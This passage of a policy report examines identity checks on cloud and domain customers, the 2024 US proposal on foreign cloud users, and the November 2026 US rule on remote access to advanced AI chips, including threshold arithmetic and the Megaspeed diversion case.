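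Errors are harder to compare. Suppose a host has 10,000 customers, of whom 50 are abusive, and 2% of the honest ones fail an identity check because their papers are missing or unreadable. The check turns away 199 honest customers and, at best, all 50 abusive ones. If the host waits for complaints instead, and 12 of the 60 it receives are wrong, it suspends 12 honest customers and 48 abusive ones. Far fewer honest customers are affected, but the 48 abusers have time to do harm before they are suspended. Waiting is clearly better if that harm is a few spam messages, but turning away 199 honest people might be worth it to prevent an attack on a hospital, provided the check would stop the attacker.

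Complaint procedures mostly protect **privacy** better than identity checks do, because the great majority of customers never receive a complaint. But a serious flaw in the American procedure is that the host sends the complainant the whole counter-notice, including the customer's name, address and phone number. Somebody who wants to unmask an anonymous critic can file a copyright complaint and wait for the critic to object. The Digital Services Act does not make customers identify themselves to the complainant in this way.

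A host can also ask for identification only after a credible complaint, as Denmark's registry does when somebody misuses a domain name. This spares nearly all honest customers the check. But an offender can abandon the account and open another, and the host will not recognise them from their identity papers unless it checks new customers too.

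## The US proposal to identify cloud customers, 2021 to 2024

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September and received 21. In October 2023, President Biden widened the task to cover foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rule in January 2024.

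The proposal does not seem to have become law. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an unofficial index page, lists no final rule for it, though such an index can miss documents. President Biden was still building on the 2021 order in January 2025, according to the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025). It is unclear whether the department has since withdrawn the proposal or left it pending. The proposal prompted the fullest US debate about identifying cloud customers before the November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power.

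### What a foreign customer would have had to show

Suppose a Brazilian games company wants to rent ten servers from an American provider. Under the proposal, the sale would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider takes the company's name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also asks where the company will use the servers from.
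2. The provider collects the same details for each beneficial owner, meaning anybody who owns at least 25% of the company or has "substantial control" over it.
3. It verifies these identities with documents, by other means or both, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.
4. If it can't, it follows its own written policy on when to refuse the customer, restrict the account or watch it more closely.
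5. It logs the internet addresses from which the company manages the account, with dates and times, and keeps all its records for two years after the account closes or was last used.

The two-year period for keeping records is shorter than the five years required of American banks and Indian hosts. The bureau also dropped the national identification numbers that the 2021 order had called for, because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

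Providers would have sent the department a yearly certificate that described their procedures, gave the number of foreign customers they had failed to verify, and listed the steps they took to stop those customers from opening new accounts. The department would not have routinely received customers' files. The proposal set no limit on how many servers one verified customer could rent, so someone with one convincing identity could have rented hundreds.

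One of the department's main complaints had been about resellers. An American reseller would have counted as a provider and needed its own customer identification program (CIP), though it could adopt its supplier's. American suppliers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers had one too. A supplier that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

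A provider would be exempt from the identity checks if the department approved its program for deterring abuse. The program had to detect warning signs, such as odd account activity or complaints from victims, and respond to them, for instance by suspending the account. The department would also consider whether the provider helped the police voluntarily and shared data on threats with other companies. This was potentially the most useful part of the proposal, because it would have rewarded companies for watching what accounts do. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosts, cloud companies and domain sellers, expected few to apply. The department set itself no deadline for a decision and could revoke an exemption at any time. One warning sign was suspicious identity papers, which a provider would see only if it already asked customers for them.

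Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Coalition objected that providers can't see what customers run on their machines. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen called the identity requirement an important step but wanted the department to hold back the AI provisions until allies had adopted matching rules.

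### Domain look-ups but not domain sales

The bureau interpreted "infrastructure" broadly. It included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors; proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic; and domain name resolution, which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. It excluded the sale of domain names, because a registrar provides no computing power or storage.

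The Coalition found this distinction baffling, since the two services work together and customers often get them from the same company. A registrar that answers look-ups for the names it sells might still have had to identify its foreign customers. The distinction also makes little sense as a way to stop abuse, because somebody setting up a phishing site needs a name as well as a server, and American registrars would have kept selling names under ICANN's much weaker checks.

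The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, wanted a broader definition. According to the Coalition, which opposed it, the association argued that infrastructure included web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment services. All of these are useful to people who run pirate film sites, though most have little to do with foreign hackers. Copyright industries had asked the EU for a similar duty to identify customers during the negotiations over the Digital Services Act.

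According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many of those who commented in 2021 wanted the rule to give American police easier access to the registrar data that European privacy law had removed from the public WHOIS directory. The proposal did not do this. SIM registration, the largest experiment with identity rules outside banking, does not appear in the bureau's summary of the comments.

### The case for keeping a record

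Foreign hackers rent American servers partly to hide where they are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* explains that their traffic then looks domestic. An attack on a power company, for example, might come from a data center in Virginia and look much like ordinary American business traffic.

The best argument for the proposal is that its records could help investigators even when a hacker signed up under a false name. Providers had told the department that they collected no uniform set of details, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Under the proposal, all providers would have had to keep each foreign customer's payment details and a log of when and from where the customer connected. If a hacker used the same card to rent several servers, investigators who found one could use the card to find the others, as shared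 phone numbers linked domains. They could then warn the people being attacked from those servers.

The bureau believed that many providers already collected most of these details. The gain would therefore have come mainly from the providers that did not, and from foreign resellers.

Displacement is also a weaker objection to this proposal than it was to identity checks on domain names. Spammers who moved from .cn to .ru in 2010 lost almost nothing, but a hacker who has to move from a US host to a foreign one no longer appears to be operating from inside the United States. The bureau also tried to prevent displacement within the country by refusing to exempt small providers as a group.

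Finally, the proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict the accounts of a particular foreign hacker, or of customers in a country from which many attacks came. Banning a named person achieves little if providers don't know who their customers are.

### The advisory committee's objections

In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the president, published *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*. The report concludes that verifying foreign customers as the 2021 order proposed "would be unlikely to decrease" their abuse of American servers. Opponents of the 2024 proposal relied heavily on this finding.

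The committee's main reason was that the hackers who worry the government most, such as those working for foreign states, are also the best at avoiding checks. They can connect through an American internet address and give an American street address and phone number, or break into a server someone else has rented. A rule aimed only at foreigners gives these hackers more reason to look American. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that shared the government's goal, likewise expected them to use stolen payment details, shell companies or accounts that had already passed a check, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024).

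Several people who briefed the committee thought that identity checks would do more harm than good. They expected the trade in stolen identities to grow, and hackers to move to foreign hosts that ignore American requests for help. They also worried that European governments would see the rule as a new form of American surveillance, and that customers in developing countries would switch to Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. Dissidents might stop using American servers for fear that their own governments would obtain the records.

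These predictions are plausible, but the committee had little evidence to test them. It relied on briefings and acknowledged that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the trade-offs or established how common the abuse was. Some government officials it heard from thought checks would make threats easier to monitor, while one said there were no data on whether they would be useful. The finding is therefore an informed judgement by people whose companies would have had to pay for the checks. Mobile operators' view of SIM registration was the same kind of judgement, and it has held up fairly well.

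The committee could have looked further for evidence. Its chapter on identity checks compares them only with banking, and it could not get data even for that. It wrote that no comparable regime for internet companies existed outside the United States, although India had ordered hosts to register their customers' names in 2022. One person had told the committee they lost business in another country, which the report does not name, because customers there refused to supply the extra details the government required. The Danish registry had published the results of its identity checks in 2018. Those checks stopped sellers of counterfeit goods. Such sellers are much less determined than state hackers, but the results suggest that a check can deter offenders who have easy alternatives.

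The committee was also judging a different plan from the one the department published four months later. The 2021 order called for national identification numbers, which the proposal left out. The proposal also covered resellers, which addressed some of the committee's concern about them. The committee's doubts about evasion apply at least as strongly to the proposal, because customers would not have to fake an identification number.

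The committee's finding, like GSMA's on SIM cards, is about the amount of abuse, not about tracing it afterwards. The committee reported only that private companies considered the benefit for tracing unproven. It accepted that identifying who was behind an attack is more feasible after the event than at sign-up, though often slow and expensive.

### Twenty minutes and $39

The bureau assumed that checking one new customer would take a manager 20 minutes and cost $39. It multiplied this by the number of providers and by the number of new accounts each would have to check in a year. Its low estimate assumed that 20 of 25 providers would have work to do.

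The Coalition thought the true cost would be far higher. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. The table applies all three prices to the bureau's figures for the number of checks.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check per provider each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Checks each year | 2,000 | 1,837,000 |
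| Cost at $39 per check | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Cost at $500 per check | $1 million | $919 million |
| Cost at $4,500 per check | $9 million | $8.3 billion |

The bank figures are a poor guide to what it costs to check an ordinary cloud customer. The banks in the survey took between 31 and 210 days over each review, much longer than it takes to open a current account. Nearly all of them had 500 to 3,000 people doing reviews, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 a month. A bank with 1,000 reviewers and 3,000 reviews a month would complete three per person. That seems more like investigating a large company's owners and sources of money than checking a passport. For a private person renting one small server, even $39 may be too high, because software can do most of the checking.

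But some cloud customers are companies with several layers of foreign owners, and the proposal would have required providers to identify the people behind them. That would clearly take more than twenty minutes. If 5% of checks cost $2,500 and the rest cost $39, the average would be about $162, four times the bureau's figure, and the high estimate would rise to nearly $300 million.

The number of checks is even less certain than the price. The bureau got its high figure by adding 1,812 telecommunications resellers to its 25 providers, though it admitted that most of the resellers probably don't sell cloud services. The Coalition pointed to a census category that fits the definition better and contains over 17,000 businesses. A thousand new accounts a year, or fewer than three a day, is also implausibly low for the four companies that dominate the market. If one of them opened a million accounts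 for foreigners in a year, it would spend $39 million at the bureau's price per check.

Setting up the system is a separate cost. The bureau allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, for developing a CIP. An unnamed member of the Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. That is only one company's figure, and the company had a reason to estimate high. But the bureau's estimate does seem incomplete, because it covers assessing risks and choosing procedures but not rebuilding the sign-up page, connecting it to an identity-checking service or storing the documents securely.

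Set-up costs would be hardest on small providers. A set-up cost of $1 million, spread over ten years, adds $100 to each check for a company with 1,000 new foreign customers a year and $1,000 for a company with 100. The smaller company might reasonably stop selling to foreigners.

The bureau estimated that all the proposal's duties together would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. It did not estimate the benefits, saying it lacked the data. The attacks at issue in the Ohio case against three Russian hosts cost victims more than $62 million. At the high estimate, the rule would have had to prevent nearly three times that much damage each year to pay for itself. That is conceivable in a country as large as the United States, but nobody has shown that identity checks would do it.

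### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

The 2021 order covered only foreign customers. The Coalition's main privacy objection was that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone, because a hacker abroad can claim to live in the United States. NSTAC had also found that companies can't quickly and accurately tell foreign customers from American ones. Americans would therefore have had to identify themselves to rent a server, or perhaps even to start a blog, because the bureau defined infrastructure so broadly.

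The proposal was unclear about whether providers had to verify American customers. The bureau said in its explanation that providers would collect basic details from all customers but verify only the foreign ones. The draft regulation listed those details only for foreign customers, yet it also required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. Because fines could reach $250,000 per violation, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a provider to ask everyone for identity documents. If a fifth of new customers were foreign, this would have meant five times as many checks as verifying only foreign customers.

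The bureau proposed that checks could depend on risk, as cloud companies had requested in 2021. Each provider could design procedures to suit its size, services and customers. For example, a provider might accept that a customer is American if they rent one small server, pay with an American bank card and connect from Ohio. It might ask for a passport if a customer who claims to live in Ohio pays in cryptocurrency, hides their location and wants 200 servers at once.

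If a provider had 10,000 new customers, 8,000 of them American, and 5% of the Americans looked suspicious, it would check all 2,000 foreigners and 400 Americans. It would not have to demand identity documents from the other 7,600. A skilled hacker would be among those 7,600, because the committee expected such people to obtain an American card, address and connection. Checks based on risk protect most people's privacy and should catch careless offenders, but they are weakest against the state hackers who were the main reason for the order.

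The Coalition also complained that the bureau never said how much checking would be enough, and it asked for clear standards that would protect providers that followed them. The bureau could fairly easily have supplied these. For example, it could have let a provider treat a customer as American if the payment card, phone number and connection all pointed to the United States and the order was small. Hackers could have used the same guidance to avoid checks, but providers would have had much less reason to collect other customers' passports.

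## Checks on buyers of large-scale computing since 2025, and how far the precedents apply

In November 2026, the United States adopted an identity rule for computing power. It deals mainly with data centers outside the United States that rent advanced AI chips to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The United States had proposed a different rule in 2024, which dealt with foreigners who rent servers from American companies.

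Washington had restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions did not cover renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy chips for a data center in Shanghai could therefore rent the same chips in Malaysia. The bureau wants to close this route, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

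### Who needs a license

The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppose a data center in Japan wants to buy 2,000 advanced chips and rent half of them to a software company in Dubai. The sale would go roughly as follows:

1. The seller and the data center find out who owns or controls the software company, directly or through other companies.
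2. If the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, they work out how much computing power it will get.
3. If the amount exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of computing power, the seller needs a license before shipping the chips. The bureau decides each application on its merits.
4. If the data center takes on such a customer only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the license.

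The list covers Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sellers need a license only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

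Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Another law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

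The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. But a company could rent 2,000 chips for its video app and use them overnight to train a language model. The provider might notice an unusual pattern of use, but could not easily tell which program caused it. Like India's rule for hosting companies, the exemption therefore depends partly on customers being honest about their purposes.

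A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files reports. The bureau issued the whole rule without first asking for comments. It is accepting them until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

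### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip takes a customer over the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for newer chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

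| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin figure uses the speed Nvidia gives for training. Nvidia gives a higher speed for running finished models, and on that basis 61 chips would be enough. The number of chips a customer can rent without a license falls with each generation, although the total computing power stays the same.

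TPP measures speed, not total work, so a customer just under the threshold can keep its chips running all year. At 40% of full speed, which is fairly typical for training, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ on eight-bit numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure between those two. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than ten times the EU figure. The TPP threshold therefore covers anyone trying to train a leading model from scratch within a year, but customers below it can still do substantial work.

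It is less clear whose chips count towards the total. The bureau's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a listed country and in others to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese customers each rented 300 B200s from one data center, none would exceed the threshold alone, but together they would be far above it. Data center operators have good reason to ask the bureau whether it counts such customers separately or together.

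### Owners rather than users

Under this rule, sellers and data centers have to find out who owns a company. They do not have to check passports, record which engineer logs in or keep a file on each user. Employees' citizenship does not affect whether a company is covered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris is covered even if its engineers are French, and a French company can employ a Chinese citizen without coming under the rule.

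This makes the rule quite different from SIM registration and from the 2024 proposal, which would have made providers identify the individuals who own a foreign company. It resembles banking law on corporate customers, except that a bank has to trace ownership to an individual, whereas a data center mainly needs to know where the parent company has its headquarters.

A headquarters is easier to change than a nationality. If the founders of a Chinese AI company set up a new parent company in Singapore and moved management there, the company might no longer count as Chinese for the license requirement, even with the same investors and engineers. The bureau expects due diligence to cover indirect ownership and control, so a nominal move should not be enough to avoid the requirement, but a real one might be. Telling the two apart takes judgement and cannot be done with a form alone.

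### The plan of 2023 and what came of it

Three years earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed that the US government require companies renting out computing power to identify customers who rented more than a threshold amount. The threshold would change over time so that it covered only the developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would work with industry to design the scheme and with other countries on matching rules.

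Egan and Heim wanted to close the gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, and to give the government early notice of sudden advances in AI, whoever made them. They also pointed out that renting allows finer control than selling, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, which nobody can do once a chip has been shipped.

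The first aim has largely become law. The November 2026 rule includes a threshold and a duty to investigate customers, though the threshold is fixed and the duty supports a licensing system rather than a register of large users. The second aim has not become law. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2024 proposal's reporting duty for cloud companies does not seem to have taken effect either.

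The government has extended customer checks further up the supply chain, to chip factories and packaging companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how they should investigate the firms whose designs they make. They must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so, as Morrison Foerster explains.

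### How a large cluster differs from a SIM card

The earlier identity rules covered products that almost anyone could afford. The table compares these products with a cluster of 758 H100s, just large enough to exceed the threshold. Entries with an asterisk are inferred rather than documented.

| | SIM card | Domain name | Small server | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A few dollars* | $2 or less for nearly half of phishing names | A few dollars a month* | About $1.4 million a month* |
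| Number of customers | Tens of millions in Pakistan alone* | Tens of millions* | Millions* | Hundreds or low thousands* |
| Time needed to check one | Minutes* | Seconds, for an emailed code* | 20 minutes, by the US estimate of 2024 | Days or weeks* |
| Ease of using a stand-in | Easy, since people sell the use of their names | Easy where answering an email is enough* | Easy, for example through a reseller* | Requires a company with money and a plausible business* |
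| What the provider sees during use | Numbers called and rough location | Very little* | Traffic and the customer's internet addresses* | Chips in use, their workload and traffic, but not usually the purpose* |
| Alternatives abroad | Foreign SIMs on roaming | Other endings, as when spammers left .cn for .ru | Foreign hosts | Few that do not depend on US technology* |

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the cluster's 758 chips cost $1.38 million for a month of 730 hours. The price may be lower under long contracts and higher during shortages.

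### Why checking large buyers is easier

A thorough check is cheap compared with a purchase of this size. Opponents of the 2024 proposal cited a survey in which the most expensive bank review cost $4,500, or about 0.3% of the cluster's rent for one month. Even the $39 check assumed by the US government equals almost eight months' rent on a server that costs $5 a month. That expense might drive small providers out of a market, but the cost of checking a cluster's renter probably would not.

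The buyer of a large cluster also goes through much of an identity check anyway. A provider that sets aside hundreds of chips for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay, so it normally negotiates a contract, looks at the accounts and deals with named employees. Adding questions about ownership need not delay the sale much.

Checks on buyers of large-scale computing also require far fewer people to give up personal information than SIM registration does. If there were 2,000 customers above the threshold worldwide, and providers recorded ten owners and directors for each, the files would cover 20,000 people. Pakistan checked the fingerprints behind tens of millions of SIMs. A leak of the computing files would still matter to the people in them, but most would be company directors whose names already appear in public registers. The checks would rarely affect bloggers, dissidents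 or people without identity papers.

A cloud provider can watch a large customer much more closely than a registrar can watch the user of a domain name. The provider knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and its engineers may talk to the customer's every week. If a customer that said it wanted to simulate weather triples its order and starts routing its traffic to Shenzhen, the provider can ask why.

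But the high price that makes checks affordable also makes evasion worthwhile. Renting the cluster for a year costs about $16.6 million, so spending $100,000 on a shell company, a local director and good lawyers would add 0.6% to a buyer's bill. Sellers of counterfeit goods hardly tried to pass Denmark's identity checks, presumably because they had cheap alternatives. A company that badly needs advanced chips has fewer alternatives and much more money, so it has strong reason to try.

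### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI computing power, is the best-documented recent example of a large buyer under investigation. US and Singaporean authorities are looking into whether it diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

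Nvidia had no difficulty identifying its customer Megaspeed, which describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through affiliates by November 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be around 115,000 chips.

Liang reports that Megaspeed was incorporated in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, which Bloomberg describes as the spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November a newly created Singaporean company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Megaspeed and Swiftdata both list the same Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, as their only director. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm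 there.

On paper, Megaspeed was a Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent and a Singaporean director. A data center that checked only the latest entry in the register would have found nothing that brought Megaspeed under the new ownership test. Going back three years would have revealed the Chinese connection, but not whether it still mattered. The register also did not fully show who ran the business. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, stopped being a director in November 2023, yet US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025.

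A lender can also influence a company without owning shares in it, so a provider that checks only shareholders can miss the lender. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The bureau's reference to "control" might cover such an arrangement if the lender could direct how the borrower used its chips, but a provider would have to read the loan contract to find out.

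The authorities acted slowly against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department (Department of Justice, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped its sales, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, which makes it very hard for them to buy American technology.

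The website Public Trust Tracker's record of the case, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), shows no public charges as of 1 December. Since February 2025, Singapore has been conducting its own investigation into suspected false declarations in server purchases, Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore's government says it asked American authorities for help that September and received "limited information or assistance".

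Without a verdict, the Megaspeed case does not prove that a shell company defeated an ownership check, and the chips may all be where the company says they are. But the case does show that a supplier learns little from knowing its immediate customer's name. The license requirement for shipments to Singapore and Malaysia may be more useful here than the ownership test, because it applies to every buyer there without an American headquarters or parent, even if the buyer's ownership raises no suspicion.

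In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert US-assembled AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By November the department had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling. These cases concern physical chips. Renting access to chips involves no shipment for customs to inspect, so investigators will depend more heavily on providers' records in those cases.

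### Split orders and resellers

A threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 B200s could create 16 subsidiaries and have each rent no more than 333 chips from a different data center. This is the same method as using one identity at each of many registrars, and providers that do not compare customer records will not detect it.

Splitting should make the threshold easier to avoid for using a leading model than for training one. The chips that train a large model exchange data constantly, so 16 groups in separate buildings would be much slower than a single cluster. When the groups run a finished model, each can answer its own users without waiting for the rest. A company could also run hundreds of small experiments this way.

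The bureau anticipated part of this. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined total of "linked data centers", which work as one unit by sharing tasks and data over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by connecting three smaller buildings. But the definition depends on how the facilities work together, so 16 unconnected operators could each honestly report a customer below the limit. Someone would have to combine their records to see that the customers had the same parent, and the rule's main provisions do not create a shared register for this.

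The rule covers "indirect" access, so a data center that rents chips to a reseller cannot check only the reseller. For example, a data center in Japan might rent 1,000 chips to a cloud company in Dubai, which rents them to 50 customers of its own. In practice, the data center has to rely on what the reseller tells it about those customers. The 2024 proposal would have required resellers to run their own identification programs. Under the new rule, the supplier instead risks penalties if it ignores warning signs. This gives it a reason to question the reseller, but there is no standard form for the reseller's answers.

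### Data centers the rule reaches poorly

Customers moving abroad to avoid checks are a smaller problem for chips than for domain names. Spammers who left .cn could choose from many other domain endings, but most advanced AI chips depend on American technology wherever their makers assemble them. The United States claims authority over such chips worldwide, so the rule still applies to a customer who moves from a Japanese data center to a Brazilian one.

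The authority the bureau claims over foreign data centers is hard to enforce. It can't readily inspect a data center in another country without that government's help, and its main threat against an uncooperative operator is to cut off future chips. An operator that plans to keep expanding will take this seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants might rent them to whoever pays, much as bulletproof hosts do with servers. The bureau says it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to intervene.

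The rule operates through exports and transfers abroad, so it also does not appear to require a license when a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, in Virginia for example. The 2024 proposal would at least have identified that customer. The gap is less serious than it would be in another country because American officials can use a court order against a data center in Virginia, but they need to know there is something to look for.

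Chinese customers can also turn to Chinese chips. These are a weaker substitute for now, and a company that has to use them needs more time and electricity for the same work. Stricter checks on rented American chips will still increase demand for Chinese ones.

### Forged documents and faces

Most providers check private customers remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the two. This relies on the assumptions that a convincing document is hard to fake and that a live face is harder. AI image and video tools have weakened both assumptions, because they can produce a matching document and moving face for a person who may not exist. A fraudster can also feed the fake video directly into the checking software in place of the camera's picture.

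In its *2026 Identity Fraud Report*, published in November 2025, the identity-checking company Entrust said that deepfakes made up one in five attempts at biometric fraud, and that deepfaked selfies had risen 58% in a year. Entrust sells protection against such attempts, and its figures cover only those it detected, so they don't show how many succeeded. NIST added safeguards against forged images and injected video to its 2025 guidelines.

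Cheaper forgeries weaken identity rules most when the product itself is cheap. In the earlier example, an offender who needed 100 domains, each with its own identity, paid $1,200 in total when identities cost $10 each. If AI tools cut the price of an identity to $1, the total would fall to $300, and most of the deterrent would disappear. Providers can respond by checking the chip inside a passport or using a national electronic ID, as Denmark does, because a forged picture would not pass either check. Customers from countries without such documents would then find it harder to buy anything.

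Sellers of large clusters are less exposed to forgery. They can insist on meeting a customer's directors, calling its bank and visiting its offices, which would be impractical for a $5 server. They can also get company records straight from the official register instead of accepting a copy. A forger would then have to get false details onto the register, which may be possible where directors' identities are checked remotely. Britain has required company directors to verify their identity since November 2025, and many do so through an app.

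A well-funded buyer may not need to forge anything, because it can register a real company, hire a real director and submit genuine documents. A seller that checks the documents carefully will confirm that they are authentic.
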